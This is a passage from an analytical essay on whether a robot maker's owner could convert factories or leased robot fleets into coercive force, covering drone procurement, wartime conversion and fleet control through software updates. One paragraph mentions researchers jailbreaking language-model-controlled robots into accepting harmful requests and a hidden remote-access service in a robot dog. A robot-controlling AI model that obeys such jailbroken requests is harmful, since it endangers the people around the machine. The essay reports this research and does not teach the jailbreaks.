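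A founder's voting majority gives him little protection against the Chinese state. According to a government document cited by Kharon, Unitree faced collapse in 2017 and emergency state money "brought it back to life." Austin Wang of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, told Kharon that rules from March 2025 barred the company from disclosing what it knew about the army's use of its robots. So a Chinese robot maker that planned to act on its own would be dealing with officials who finance it, regulate it and can silence it. But the secrecy could also hide its plans from everyone outside the government.

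### How Washington and Kyiv buy drones

American buying is more open and more competitive. The Pentagon launched its Drone Dominance programme in December 2025, with plans to put $1 billion into the domestic drone market, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026). Firms compete in rounds, and higher-ranked firms get larger orders. In the second round, 49 companies entered a qualifier. Each firm that qualified had about five weeks to deliver 120 drones with weapon payloads and had to team up with a "lethality provider" for the weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*. Judges also assessed factories and supply chains.

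The top two firms, both Californian start-ups founded in 2023, won orders for 22,000 of the roughly 60,000 drones planned for the round. Neros, whose founders raced drones, won an order for 14,000 worth over $100 million, including the explosive payloads, according to Defense Daily's *Neros Says Gauntlet II Order For Drones And Explosive Payloads*. That is a little over $7,000 a drone. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, created the other firm, Perennial Autonomy. A wealthy individual can therefore legally own a weapons maker in the United States, provided the government is the customer.

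Ukrainian military units choose their own equipment, and the state pays for it, on DOT-Chain Defence, an online marketplace that opened in July 2025. It lists products from 300 makers and has delivered more than 1.5 million drones and other items, worth over 100 billion hryvnias, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine's army receives over 1.5 mln drones and other assets*. When the general staff lists drones to buy, it specifies technical characteristics but not the maker. A ranking based on combat data then determines the product, as LB.ua's *Міноборони* (2026) explains. The defence ministry is now moving purchases to tenders in which the lowest price is the main criterion, according to LB.ua's *Раніше це був закритий клуб* (2026).

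Both governments can drop a maker whose drones perform badly, but they also make private arms factories grow. The head of Ukraine's procurement agency said in August that makers whose products were regularly chosen by military units had increased their capacity severalfold in six months (*Military receives over million drones through DOT-Chain Defence in year*). Few of these firms are converted civilian businesses, since Neros and most Ukrainian makers designed for war from the start. Skydio is closer to conversion because it gave up consumers for police and military customers, but it did so openly and with the government's approval. Ground robots are still a small part of the trade, making up 3,608 of the about one million items that DOT-Chain Defence supplied in 2026 up to September, according to *Defense Forces have received over million UAVs and pieces of equipment* (2026).

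### A defence contract as a check and as a licence

A state customer may watch a private power seeker more closely, because its officials visit the factory, test the products and can cancel the order. But it also gives him a lawful reason to do work that would otherwise reveal his intentions. A firm with a defence contract can develop, at public expense, the weapons, hardening and secure command systems that civilian robots lack. It can also hire people who know how to use them and legally keep parts of the work secret.

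A defence contract could lengthen or shorten warning time. In the earlier invented example, the opportunist needed four months to convert and had a 41% chance of doing so unnoticed. If the contract made explosives and test firings look routine, and this halved the monthly risk of discovery to 10%, his chance would rise to 66%. If it brought resident inspectors who raised the monthly risk to 30%, his chance would fall to 24%.

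The buying rules described above point more towards the first outcome. Judges in the American programme rate performance and production, Ukrainian units want good drones quickly, and the Chinese ban was for dishonest bidding. These are ordinary buyers' concerns, and none is aimed at an owner who might turn on the state. Late deliveries also create pressure to relax controls. According to RUSI's commentary, fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 drones and other systems ordered under the Pentagon's drone initiative had arrived by mid-2026. A government that far behind will be reluctant to add inspections that slow deliveries further.

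Contracts can still limit what the firm keeps. Finished drones go to the army, so a maker that delivers monthly holds roughly a month's output. If an order for 14,000 were spread evenly over a year, that would be fewer than 1,200 armed drones, which is enough to do terrible damage but is not an army. If the army bought the explosives from a separate company and fitted them at a military depot, the maker would hold almost no armed drones. Requiring firms to team up with a weapons supplier is a step in that direction, but Neros's order covers drones and payloads together.

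Severini instead warns that the customer could become the weaker party. He reports that during the Iran war, SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled over the subscription tier used to control unmanned munitions, and the cost of each drone doubled. He also doubts that nationalisation would help, because the value of such firms lies in their capacity to innovate and their staff could leave. His argument is about bargaining power, and he does not claim that a firm could defeat the state or would try. His point about staff also applies to a founder. If engineers would quit after a government seized their company, many would presumably quit if its owner attacked the government, which would weaken the owner as long as the firm still needed them.

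A firm that does both civilian and defence work looks more useful to a planner than a pure robot-leasing business or a pure arms maker. The civilian side would provide the fleet, the revenue and customers who would object to a shutdown, while the defence side would provide weapons expertise and a reason for secrecy. If the example company took a defence contract, it would no longer fit the description of a firm with no weapons, and an inspector could no longer treat weapons there as a sign that something had gone wrong.

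If commercial robots mostly end up with governments, as the second objection holds, the danger may also shift to whoever commands the army or the police, the person best placed to misuse them. *China's War Wolves* (Singleton, Burnham and colleagues, 2026), a memo for a Washington think tank that campaigns for a harder line on China, cites public tenders in which the People's Armed Police sought robot-dog support services through firms including Unitree. That force handles riots and internal security. An official who controlled it would need a robot company's founder only as a supplier.

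## How fast factories could switch to military output

A robot factory can help someone seize power only once it makes machines that can be used for coercion. The time this takes depends mostly on how much the military product differs from the civilian one. Past conversions took from under a month to more than three years, and governments ordered and paid for nearly all of them. An owner acting against his own state would have to pay for the same work himself, without telling his suppliers why.

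### What has to change in a factory

Factory conversion has five overlapping stages. Engineers settle on a design the factory can build, toolmakers supply the dies, fixtures and test rigs, buyers find suppliers for parts the old product did not contain, and testers look for faults in the finished machine. In the last stage, the ramp-up, output climbs as workers and managers learn the job. In the year to January 1944, the labour needed to build one B-24 bomber at Consolidated Vultee's San Diego plant fell from 24,800 hours to 14,500, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces.

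If the military product is nearly the civilian one, the first three stages almost disappear. Army trucks are much like civilian ones, and motor vehicles and their parts made up more than 70% of the American car industry's munitions output in 1940 and more than 56% in 1941. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, the preceding chapter of the same history, says that this work needed "little if any conversion".

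Starting from a civilian drone shortens testing less than it shortens other steps, because a camera drone adapted to carry a weapon has a new, dangerous part that still needs testing. Production can ramp up quickly if the line is already running and suppliers can keep up.

A humanoid robot that only watches a gate could be converted without new parts. Adding armour makes it heavier, so it also needs stronger motors and a larger battery, and most of its parts end up being new.

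### American car plants in the Second World War

The American car industry is the usual example of a fast conversion. The government froze car sales on 1 January 1942, and carmakers built no civilian cars from February 1942 to October 1945, according to *The Auto Industry Goes to War*, a page for history teachers. By June 1942 about 66% of the industry's machine tools were in use for war work, and *Expansion of Aircraft Production* treats most of the conversion as finished by then, so it appears to have taken five months.

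The work had begun two years earlier, when President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes in May 1940. Packard then took on production of British aircraft engines, and Ford agreed in September to build a plant for American ones. In May 1941 the government ordered a 20% cut in car production, starting that August. By the attack on Pearl Harbor the car industry already had a munitions programme worth $4 billion, so the five months of 1942 followed a long period of planning, surveying and building.

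The delay came mainly from companies protecting their sales and profits rather than from engineering. No carmaker would convert its own plants while its rivals went on selling cars, so the government paid for new plants and tools for the carmakers. Over the war, it provided 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants. In the summer of 1940, aircraft makers refused contracts because Congress had lowered the limit on their profits. Seven weeks after Congress voted money for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33.

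A founder who wanted the machines for himself would not have to negotiate profits with anyone. But he would have to pay for them himself, and nobody would order his competitors to stop selling while his production lines were busy making them.

The firms also underestimated, or understated, how much they could convert. In 1940 and 1941 they said that only 10 or 15% of their machine tools could make munitions, while union leaders and toolmakers said 50%. The eventual share was 66%, which is a reason to be wary of a robot maker's estimate of how much of its own plant could be converted.

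Aircraft took much longer than trucks. The following averages come from *Expansion of Aircraft Production*:

- A new assembly plant took 31 months from the start of construction to full operation, and 18 of those passed before the first acceptable plane.
- Switching a working plant to a different type of plane took 28 months, although the old type stayed in production for part of that time.
- Converting a car-engine factory to aircraft engines took about 23 months. That was no quicker than building a new engine plant, because the special machinery took as long to make as the building.

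Many factory machines can now be reprogrammed to cut different parts, so these times are probably longer than a switch would take today. Tesla's change from cars to humanoid robots is a more recent example. Production on the new lines began about five months after the old line stopped, and the full rate is at least a year further off. Tesla already had a working design, and it was replacing one civilian product with another.

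### Willow Run

Ford's government-financed Willow Run plant in Michigan was strictly a new factory, not a conversion, but it is the best test of whether a carmaker's methods carry over to a complicated weapon. Ford's managers went to study the B-24 at Consolidated, its designer, in January 1941, and in March 300 men began clearing the woodland, according to a chronology by Sherman in a local newspaper. A caption in The Henry Ford's *Edsel Ford, P.E. Martin, and Charles Sorensen Breaking Ground* dates the groundbreaking to 17 September 1940, four months before the visit, but the photograph may show the engine plant that Ford agreed to build in Dearborn that September.

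Willow Run began producing complete bombers in September 1942, eighteen months after workers started clearing the woodland. Sources disagree on which month of 1944 was its peak. The official history gives 428 bombers in August, while The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* gives 453 in April, or one every 63 minutes. Both months were more than three years after the clearing began.

Ford delivered 6,791 complete B-24s by June 1945, but only 1,315 of them before 1944, or about 82 a month over sixteen months. That was 19% of the official peak rate. These figures exclude 1,893 kits that Ford shipped for other firms to assemble. Ford's method needed a fixed design, but the government kept changing the B-24, and each change required expensive work on the tools. In September 1943 the Air Forces' procurement command seriously suggested that the government take over the plant's management.

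Factories were also short of people. The five leading aircraft makers employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later. *The Production Record* cites a study that found the time needed to train and organise managers was one of the main limits on the speed of the expansion.

The Air Forces dealt with the design changes by letting factories build a basic model and modifying the finished planes afterwards. This moved the work elsewhere but didn't reduce it much, since the modification centres employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. Software updates could partly do the same for robots. They could save months on changes that software can make, but they can't add armour.

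### Was wartime conversion efficient?

US factories built about 16 times as many military planes in 1944 as in 1940, and their total weight was about 45 times as great. But some economic historians doubt that this was the miracle of efficiency people remember.

The main sceptic is Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*. He estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to labour and capital combined) fell by 1.40% a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising by 3.05% a year between 1929 and 1941. His main explanation is that the war forced sudden and radical changes in what factories made. He illustrates this with an imaginary economy that builds only bombers. The cost of a B-24 falls with practice until production stops. Factories then install new tools and start building the B-29 at a much higher cost, which also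 falls with practice. Costs fall in almost every month, yet bomber production need not be more efficient at the end than at the start.

*Economics of the Second World War*, an introduction to a symposium on Field's book, describes his argument as being about production that shifted to industries with little or no experience of it. Rockoff's *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* finds the book persuasive. Field names the economist Robert Gordon as someone who still does not accept the argument. Field compares two peacetime years because government price controls make wartime output hard to value. His figure therefore includes the cost of converting to war production and back to civilian goods.

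Conversion can be both fast and wasteful if a government is willing to pay, and the American aircraft programme cost almost $45 billion, so Field's finding does not show that conversion was slow. The finding matters more for a private owner, whose robots would cost more and be built more slowly than the civilian figures suggest, at a time when he was no longer selling any.

### Ventilators in 2020

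The best recent example of fast conversion is from 2020, when American carmakers switched to making ventilators. General Motors announced on 20 March that it would work with Ventec, a small ventilator maker, and the first machines left its electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, in mid-April. Ford began production on 20 April at a parts plant in Michigan. The US health department had ordered 30,000 ventilators from General Motors for about $489 million, and 50,000 from General Electric, Ford's partner, for about $336 million. Both carmakers finished around the end of August.

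General Motors and Ford began making ventilators quickly because they skipped the design stage. General Motors built a version of a ventilator that Ventec already sold, and Ford built one under licence from Airon, another small maker. The carmakers added space, trained workers and purchasing departments that could find hundreds of parts in a few weeks. The pandemic had also shut their car plants, so they gave up few sales.

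An owner converting in secret could not have called suppliers all over the country and told them it was an emergency, as those purchasing departments did.

### Ukraine and Alabuga

Ukraine has expanded military production faster than any other country this decade. It built 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*.

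Figures for Ukraine's drone production in 2026 vary widely. The defence ministry planned for more than 7 million drones (Wall, 2026, *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*). President Zelensky said in July that the country was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Independent analysts expected 5 or 6 million (TechRadar, *More than any other country in the world*).

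Part of the gap comes from counting different things. The figure of more than 8 million in the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026) is a production capacity and covers only first-person-view (FPV) drones, small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, usually into the target. Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expects 8 to 9 million FPV drones to be built this year, according to UA.NEWS's *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). The defence ministry said in October that drone deliveries to it were almost 3.7 times those of a year before. The headline of Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) presents this as a rise in production, but some of the increase may come from the ministry buying a larger share of what factories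 already made.

Under the ministry's plan, Ukrainian output would have doubled about once a year since 2023. American output of military planes also doubled about once a year, growing about 16-fold in four years. Two cases are weak evidence, but both countries were at war and the state bought everything that worked, and neither sustained much more than one doubling a year in the number of machines.

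The state paid for most of Ukraine's drones. Its procurement agency supplied 2.4 million of the roughly 3 million FPV drones that the army obtained in 2025 (Hubina, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*, 2025). *Game of drones* (2025), by OSW, a Warsaw research centre on Eastern Europe, describes how volunteers raised money from the public early in the war to fill the gap, and how many small makers began in home workshops. Foreign governments now contribute as well.

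Little of this was factory conversion. New company registrations in the aircraft industry rose from 41 in 2022 to 183 in 2024, and most of the growth came from firms like these. Testing slowed suppliers down. From December 2024 they had to certify their drones, which OSW says lengthened procurement and exposed it to corruption. In autumn 2025 the army's drone forces were using more than 250 different models.

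Ukraine's drones depend on civilian industry in China. In 2024, Ukraine imported nearly 600,000 Chinese drones weighing up to 7 kg, 98% of its imports in that weight class. Ukrainian makers buy Chinese motors, batteries, cameras and electronics. China also supplies about 90% of the available fibre-optic thread, which some drones trail in place of a radio link. In August 2026, Radio Svoboda (2026) reported in *Дронова війна України оголила незручну залежність від Китаю* that Ukraine still relied heavily on cheaper Chinese components.

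OSW thinks a crippling embargo is unlikely because most of the goods pass through third countries such as Poland, so China would have to stop selling to everybody to enforce one. The parts makers probably had to convert very little, since a motor for a hobbyist's drone also works in a military one.

Russia's largest drone site is at Alabuga, a special economic zone in Tatarstan that the government set up to attract civilian manufacturers. Russia bought the design of the Shahed, a long-range attack drone, from Iran. Documents that the *Washington Post* published in 2023 describe a plan to build 6,000 by September 2025, first by assembling Iranian kits and then by gradually switching to Russian parts. Ukrainian military intelligence put output at about 2,700 in 2023 and 5,760 in the first nine months of 2024. By mid-2025 it estimated output at about 2,700 a month, plus a similar number of cheap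 decoys. These are estimates by Russia's enemy, but they fit the scale of Russian attacks in 2025.

The Russian state ordered and financed the programme, and the plant was new. The civilian zone provided land, power, roads and a labour force, including students from its own technical college. The factory started by assembling drones from kits, so they entered service before it could make most of the parts.

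### What China's drone plants could make

Chinese camera-drone factories are the clearest case of plants that could skip most stages of conversion, because small drones need so little modification for military use. Estimates of their potential military output are poor. Some Western defence commentators claim that China could convert its industry within a year and build a billion armed drones annually, usually without counting the assembly lines or parts required. A billion quadcopters a year would need four billion motors, and would be about 250 times as many drones as Ukraine built in 2025.

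The evidence is better for a lower bound on military output. China's parts makers already supply much of what goes into several million Ukrainian drones a year, and into many Russian ones, alongside their civilian trade. They could presumably supply their own army with parts for a similar number of drones without building anything new. Estimating how much more they could make would require figures that DJI and its suppliers do not publish.

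### Could car plants build humanoids?

The same question arises in the opposite direction, because car plants could become robot plants. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimated in January 2025 that converted car plants might build about a billion humanoids a year, perhaps within five years. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reasons from weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at about 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. If a robot weighs 80 kg and the plants turn out half as much weight in robots as in cars, then

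135 billion kg × 0.5 ÷ 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year,

which he rounds to a billion.

Todd says this would happen only if robots were good enough to replace human workers, since otherwise nobody would want that many. He thinks growth would take far longer without car plants, because going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes 17 years even if output doubles annually. He asks readers who know manufacturing to correct him. A commenter on his site argues that factories are rarely the bottleneck. A large plant depends on a whole region of suppliers, and robot joints are precision parts that workers still largely assemble by hand, so the commenter expects the expansion to take 20 years. In the replies to *How quickly could robots scale up?* on the forum LessWrong, one reader notes that a robot has more motors and joints than a car, and Todd mentions a suggestion that a billion robots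 a year would need ten times the world's present lithium output.

Weight is a weak basis for an estimate because, as the LessWrong reader points out, most of a car's weight is in pressed steel, castings and the battery, and the plants that make those can't make finger joints. The estimate is better treated as an upper limit on what the metal and floor space would allow. Wartime growth was also much slower than the growth Todd describes. American military plane output grew 16-fold in four years, while going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years means multiplying output by 100,000. The comparison is a little unfair to Todd, since the American government eventually had all the planes it wanted.

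Robots that build robots would not change this at first, since Davidson and Hadshar think it would still be years before anyone had millions.

Todd's argument is about civilian robots, but it is also relevant to open build-up. If he is even roughly right, the example company's output of 5,000 humanoids a month would be small within a decade, and many firms and governments would have access to plants of that size.

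### The example company's first year

The effect of delay and ramp-up on output fits in one line:

output by month *T* = line rate × share of rate reached × (*T* − delay)

The delay covers design, tooling, new suppliers and testing, and output is zero until it ends. The share is the converted factory's average output after the delay, as a fraction of the normal line rate.

Suppose the example company decides to make a military humanoid that differs a good deal from its leased one. The change takes six months, and afterwards the line runs at half its old rate. After a year it has built

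5,000 × 0.5 × (12 − 6) = 15,000 machines.

If the military version is nearly the civilian one, the change might take one month and the line might recover to 80%:

5,000 × 0.8 × (12 − 1) = 44,000 machines.

Past cases suggest that these values are plausible but not cautious. The ventilator makers had a delay of about a month, even with finished designs and public money. Willow Run ran at 19% of its peak rate for its first sixteen months and at about 47% over its life. With Willow Run's eighteen-month delay, the example company would have produced nothing after a year. The formula also treats the share as constant, but real output climbs over time, so the formula overstates output in the early months.

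It can also be used in reverse to find the conversion time for a force of a chosen size. If the owner needs 10,000 machines, conversion takes ten months in the first case and three and a half in the second. The earlier invented comparison gave the authorities a 20% chance of noticing an open conversion each month, so the owner would go unnoticed 11% of the time in the slow case and 46% in the fast one, against 30% for the five-year covert build-up. Even with the fast conversion, the open route is more likely to go unnoticed than the covert one only if the owner needs fewer than about 18,000 machines.

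He also earns no lease income from the machines he keeps. At the invented cost of $30,000 each, 44,000 humanoids would come to $1.3 billion, slightly more than the whole fleet of 100,000 earns in a year. Lenders and customers waiting for deliveries would ask where the robots were.

A small military order can shorten the delay before a factory starts switching to military output. From 1938 the US Congress allowed "educational orders", small contracts that let a firm learn to make a military item before a war. The Air Corps got little money for them until 1941, when $11 million went to prepare Ford, Chrysler and Hudson to make heavy bombers. A robot firm that takes a modest defence contract gets the same head start, whatever the purpose of the contract.

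### The scarcest input

Machines leaving a factory are not yet a force. They also need such things as munitions, secure radios, spare batteries and people who can direct them. If each machine needs some of every input and nothing can replace a missing one, then

usable force = the number of machines that the scarcest input can equip.

Suppose that after a year the example company has its 44,000 humanoids, secure radios for 6,000 of them and munitions for 2,000. It could field 2,000 armed humanoids, and a second humanoid factory would not increase that number. It could field 6,000 for a job that needs radios but no weapons.

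In several of the cases, something other than factory capacity was the limit. By late 1943 the United States had more aircraft plant than it could use, but deliveries were late because of poor management and shortages of materials and labour. In 1940 the union leader Walter Reuther had proposed that idle car plants build 500 fighter planes a day. According to the official history, the air forces needed bombers more, and building so many fighters would have used up the materials for them. In 2020, while carmakers were building ventilators, many hospitals were shorter of trained intensive-care staff than of ventilators.

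For some time, a shortage of money limited Ukraine's drone production. Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, said in October 2025 that the country could build 20 million drones in 2026 if its partners helped with financing, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Ukraine plans to build 20 million drones in 2026*. Money may now be less of a constraint, since 15.4 billion euros of the EU defence support available to Ukraine by the end of 2026 was still unused in October, according to the Kyiv Independent.

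A shortage of one part doesn't always limit output if a substitute exists. Estimates cited by OSW suggest that jamming stopped up to 75% of the drones that both sides used in 2024. Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming because they use no radio link, so a shortage of jam-resistant radios no longer capped the number of usable drones. But makers then needed fibre-optic thread, most of it from China, and its supply became the new limit.

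For a founder acting alone, munitions are probably the tightest limit, at least in countries where few firms make them and the government is the main buyer. He could not convert a humanoid line to make them, because explosives need different plants, skills and licences. The example company already has 100,000 humanoids in service, so if radios or weapons cap the force at a few thousand, another 44,000 would help only if they could do something the old ones cannot.

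## How fast machines already in service could be turned to coercion

Robots already in customers' buildings need no factory time, so a fleet looks like a much faster route to force than a production line. When RethinkX writes that a robot workforce could change roles in an afternoon, it is talking about fleets and assuming that new software does most of the work. But an update would be enough only if five conditions held at once:

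- The maker can reach the machine through the update channel.
- The people around the machine leave it switched on.
- It can do the new task with the body it has.
- It has power and communications for as long as the task lasts.
- It is where the task is.

How demanding these conditions are depends on what the owner wants. The owner could use the robots as an armed force, for policing and crowd control (controlling where people go, with or without weapons), or for surveillance, or could withdraw a service that customers depend on. Surveillance and withdrawal would probably be possible years before a civilian fleet could serve as soldiers or guards, because robots need no new skills to watch people or stop working.

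### Control of the update channel

A leased robot gets software updates much as a phone does. The maker writes a new version and distributes it from its servers, and each robot installs it after checking that it came from the maker. An update can change how a humanoid walks, which jobs it will do, what its cameras record and whether it starts.

Software updates can reach machines very fast. On 19 July 2024 the American security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million machines, and some airlines and hospitals took days to recover. But a single mistake can break a machine, whereas giving a robot a new skill takes software that somebody has written and tested on real robots. That work counts towards the conversion time even if the update arrives in minutes.

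No maker can reach every machine, because some customers keep their robots on closed networks and others try each update on a few machines first. A leasing company can require a permanent connection in its contracts, so 90% is a reasonable guess for the share of machines the example company could reach. A maker that sells its robots would probably reach fewer.

In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, and Boulanin, of the peace research institute SIPRI, warn that hackers could also take control of machines by exploiting flaws in open-source robot software. They cite research in which most users of ROS, a widely used set of open-source robot software, admitted to investing too little in security.

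In 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree's Go1 robot dog came with an undocumented remote-access service that let anyone with the right key see through its cameras and move it. Unitree shut the service down, saying a hacker had obtained the key. Later that year the two described a flaw in newer Unitree models, including humanoids, that could let one compromised robot compromise others nearby. Some robots also take instructions through a language model that is supposed to refuse harmful requests. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (cited by Righetti and Boulanin) got three such systems to accept harmful requests.

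This research shows that outsiders can reach individual robots without the user's consent, but there is no public case of anyone directing thousands of them at once.

A manufacturer doesn't need a security flaw to take control of its robots, because it already controls their updates. A flaw would mostly be a danger to the manufacturer, since someone else could use it to seize or stop the fleet. The state could also stop the fleet without a flaw. If police entered the company's offices and one engineer cooperated, a shutdown command would reach the robots as quickly as the hostile update had. The manufacturer could prevent this by disconnecting the robots from its servers, but then it couldn't direct them either, and today's humanoids need a lot of direction.

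### Armed force

The best evidence that civilian machines can quickly become weapons comes from Ukraine. Righetti and Boulanin describe soldiers there modifying commercial drones with the help of 3D printing and free software. Many Ukrainian-made one-way attack drones now run Betaflight, an open-source program for flying small drones. Islamic State has used commercial drones and open-source software for almost a decade, partly to get around no-fly zones.

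The soldiers could convert drones quickly because they had physical access to them. They could add parts, and replace the maker's software if it got in the way. A maker trying to convert its customers' drones remotely would find many of them stored with flat batteries. Ukraine has enormous numbers of drones, but its losses are also enormous. An army that receives millions of drones a year can absorb such losses, but the owner of a fixed fleet could not.

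Righetti and Boulanin are mainly worried about openness. They argue that published research, designs and code help states, militias and individuals build mobile weapons, and that robotics, unlike nuclear or biological research, has no specific regulation and little guidance on what to release. They want to keep the field open, but propose teaching roboticists about misuse, rewarding risk assessment, restricting access to the riskiest material and agreeing on red lines. These measures might stop outsiders from misusing the work of honest roboticists, but they would do little about a maker who misuses his own machines, because he doesn't need anyone else's code.

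Armies have also armed commercial robot dogs, in very small numbers. The US Marine Corps trials and the 2024 exercise in Cambodia are two examples. According to the Reuters report in The Standard, Chinese state television has also shown a modified Unitree B1 firing a mounted assault rifle. RethinkX writes that several armies have modified Unitree's robots. If they did so without permission, as Unitree says, they didn't need the company's help, and the company did not stop them.

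An army can apparently arm a civilian robot almost as soon as the model exists. Unitree presented the AS2-W, a wheeled robot dog, only weeks after an armed version had appeared in joint drills in Mongolia, according to *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026). But a workshop can fit weapons to a few robots for an exercise, and soldiers who own the robots can do it openly. The reports give no figures for how often the robots fell over, lost their connection or missed. As of August 2026, walking robots were not yet widely deployed on battlefields, according to Reuters.

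Humanoid robots are further behind. Foundation, a San Francisco start-up, designed its Phantom robot for both military and civilian work and sent two to Ukraine in February 2026, where they mostly did logistics in dangerous areas. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots*, citing CNBC, reports that each carries about 20 kg, costs about $150,000, is not waterproof and has too little battery life for large-scale use. At the company's premises, a BBC journalist saw the same model without a battery and unable to get up after a fall, according to Hiru News' *could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield*.

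Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, told the BBC that the US military's pilot covers handling weapons but not firing them, and that arming the robots was part of the testing in Ukraine. He also told Euronews that he expects to begin testing weapon options in 2027, according to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*. Foundation wants armed humanoids, has $24 million in research contracts and no reason to hide its work. If its robots are still mostly carrying supplies, an owner trying to arm warehouse robots in secret is unlikely to make faster progress.

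The US Army's humanoid contest of September 2026 gave similar results. Military Times' *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that it drew 103 entries and that officials picked five winners after a live test. Only one winner, the Florida research institute IHMC, entered a complete humanoid. The others offered power supplies, fingertip sensors and software that follows radio traffic. IHMC's robot, Alex, walked through a field on spoken commands, but a person steered it through the woods by remote control. It tried to shovel dirt into a bucket and missed, then collapsed and was taken away on a gurney. Robert Griffin of IHMC said the Army's requirements were beyond the state of the art, and that no robot could, for example, run at 28 miles an hour with a 50-pound load and operate for 24 hours.

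China showed a humanoid robot soldier in late 2026. State television filmed it crawling forward and placing a demolition charge, with three four-legged "robot wolves" nearby, and a reporter wearing a control device made it copy her movements. Military commentator Song Zhongping said that, judging from the video, it still needed a person to steer it round obstacles, according to Global Times' *China unveils humanoid robot soldier, showcases human-machine combat integration*. Gândul's *China a prezentat, pentru prima dată, un robot militar umanoid* reports that Reuters could not establish whether the army has put such robots into operational units. Chinese military researchers have modelled humanoids in an urban assault force and behind enemy lines, according to The Star's *From dance floor to war* (2026), but these are scenarios for eventual use.

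The need for remote control is a serious problem for a private owner. If each robot needs its own operator, the owner of 2,250 robots would have to recruit 2,250 people willing to take part, with all the risks of exposure that robots were supposed to remove.

Someone turning civilian robots to coercion would do better with wheeled machines than legged ones. Ukraine's experience favours wheeled machines for their endurance, survivability and lower cost, according to Parakilas (2026), in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*. Warehouses have many wheeled robots, but these need smooth floors.

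Fitting weapons also takes people. Suppose one technician needs two hours per robot, an invented figure. Converting 2,250 robots would then take 4,500 hours, or nine days for fifty people working ten hours a day. If each person has a 3% chance of reporting the owner, as assumed earlier, there is a 22% chance that none of the fifty does. A robot that could pick up a weapon made for people would not need one fitted, but it would need good hands, which humanoid makers have not yet built.

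Conversion could become faster. Dean Fankhauser, who runs an advisory firm on humanoid robots, told the BBC that commercial models can barely handle warehouse packing, let alone open a door, but that this might change in five or ten years. Righetti and Boulanin note that AI models for robots increasingly work across different bodies and sensors, so they take less engineering to misuse. If the example company's robots ran on such a model, retraining them for guard duty might take weeks, and the main obstacles would then be the conditions that software cannot meet.

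### Policing and crowd control

Robots that patrol a street or guard a gate need fewer skills than soldiers, and some already work alongside police. Humanoids have patrolled with officers in Shenzhen and help direct traffic in Wuhan and Shanghai, according to VietNamNet's *Sự thật phía sau video robot Trung Quốc tập bắn súng*. The same article reports that the German broadcaster DW found that viral videos of Unitree humanoids firing guns were AI-generated. The robot maker Foundation is in contact with the US Department of Homeland Security about patrols on the southern border and plans to lease its robots for around $100,000 a year each, according to Politis' *Η Ουκρανία δοκιμάζει στο πεδίο της μάχης τα πρώτα ανθρωποειδή ρομπότ*.

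Controlling people who do not want to obey is much harder. In October 2026 Unitree advertised the H2-X, a "guardian" humanoid, in a video in which it confronts a man with a knife. Unitree did not say whether the robot acted on its own or followed a routine, according to ETV Bharat's *Unitree's New 'Kung Fu Robot' Wants To Protect Users From Danger* (2026). The claimed eight-hour battery life is for standing, and Unitree tells customers in the video to stay two to three metres away while the robot moves. Protesters would soon learn to fool such robots. Griffin told the BBC that soldiers have easily fooled AI systems by somersaulting or putting cardboard boxes over their heads.

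In Shenzhen, people obey the patrol because officers accompany the robot and the courts back the officers. The example company has no such support. Its robots could block a doorway or frighten people for an evening, but a crowd would soon stop being afraid if it realised that the robots had no authority and could not get up after a fall.

Robots are also harder to keep powered and connected in the street. A leased robot working indoors uses its customer's charger and often the customer's network, but outside it depends on its battery and a mobile network that another company runs. A government could order that company to block the robots' traffic, possibly within hours.

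### Surveillance

Surveillance would require almost no conversion. A robot that works among people already has cameras, and many makers collect video to train their AI. A maker's owner would only have to change which recordings the company keeps and who looks at them. The robots could keep stacking boxes, so customers would have no obvious reason to switch them off.

People also get used to robots. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, told the BBC that human-like machines may come to seem familiar and trustworthy, and lead people to misjudge danger. She was talking about weapons, but people overlook cameras much more easily.

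Robots' recordings can travel further than the people in them expect. In December 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that images from test versions of an iRobot robot vacuum cleaner had ended up on social media after contractors labelled them for AI training. The people filmed had agreed to take part and nobody was trying to coerce them, but the images left their homes by an ordinary commercial route. The Go1 findings show that outsiders can also get access to a robot's camera.

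How much the owner could learn depends on where the robots work. A humanoid in a warehouse records pallets and workers, which might help him against a union but not against a government. Robots in hotels, hospitals, law firms and government offices would reveal much more. The owner would also need AI to sort through the recordings. If half of the example company's fleet recorded eight hours a day, it would produce 400,000 hours of video daily, and watching it all would take 50,000 people working eight-hour days.

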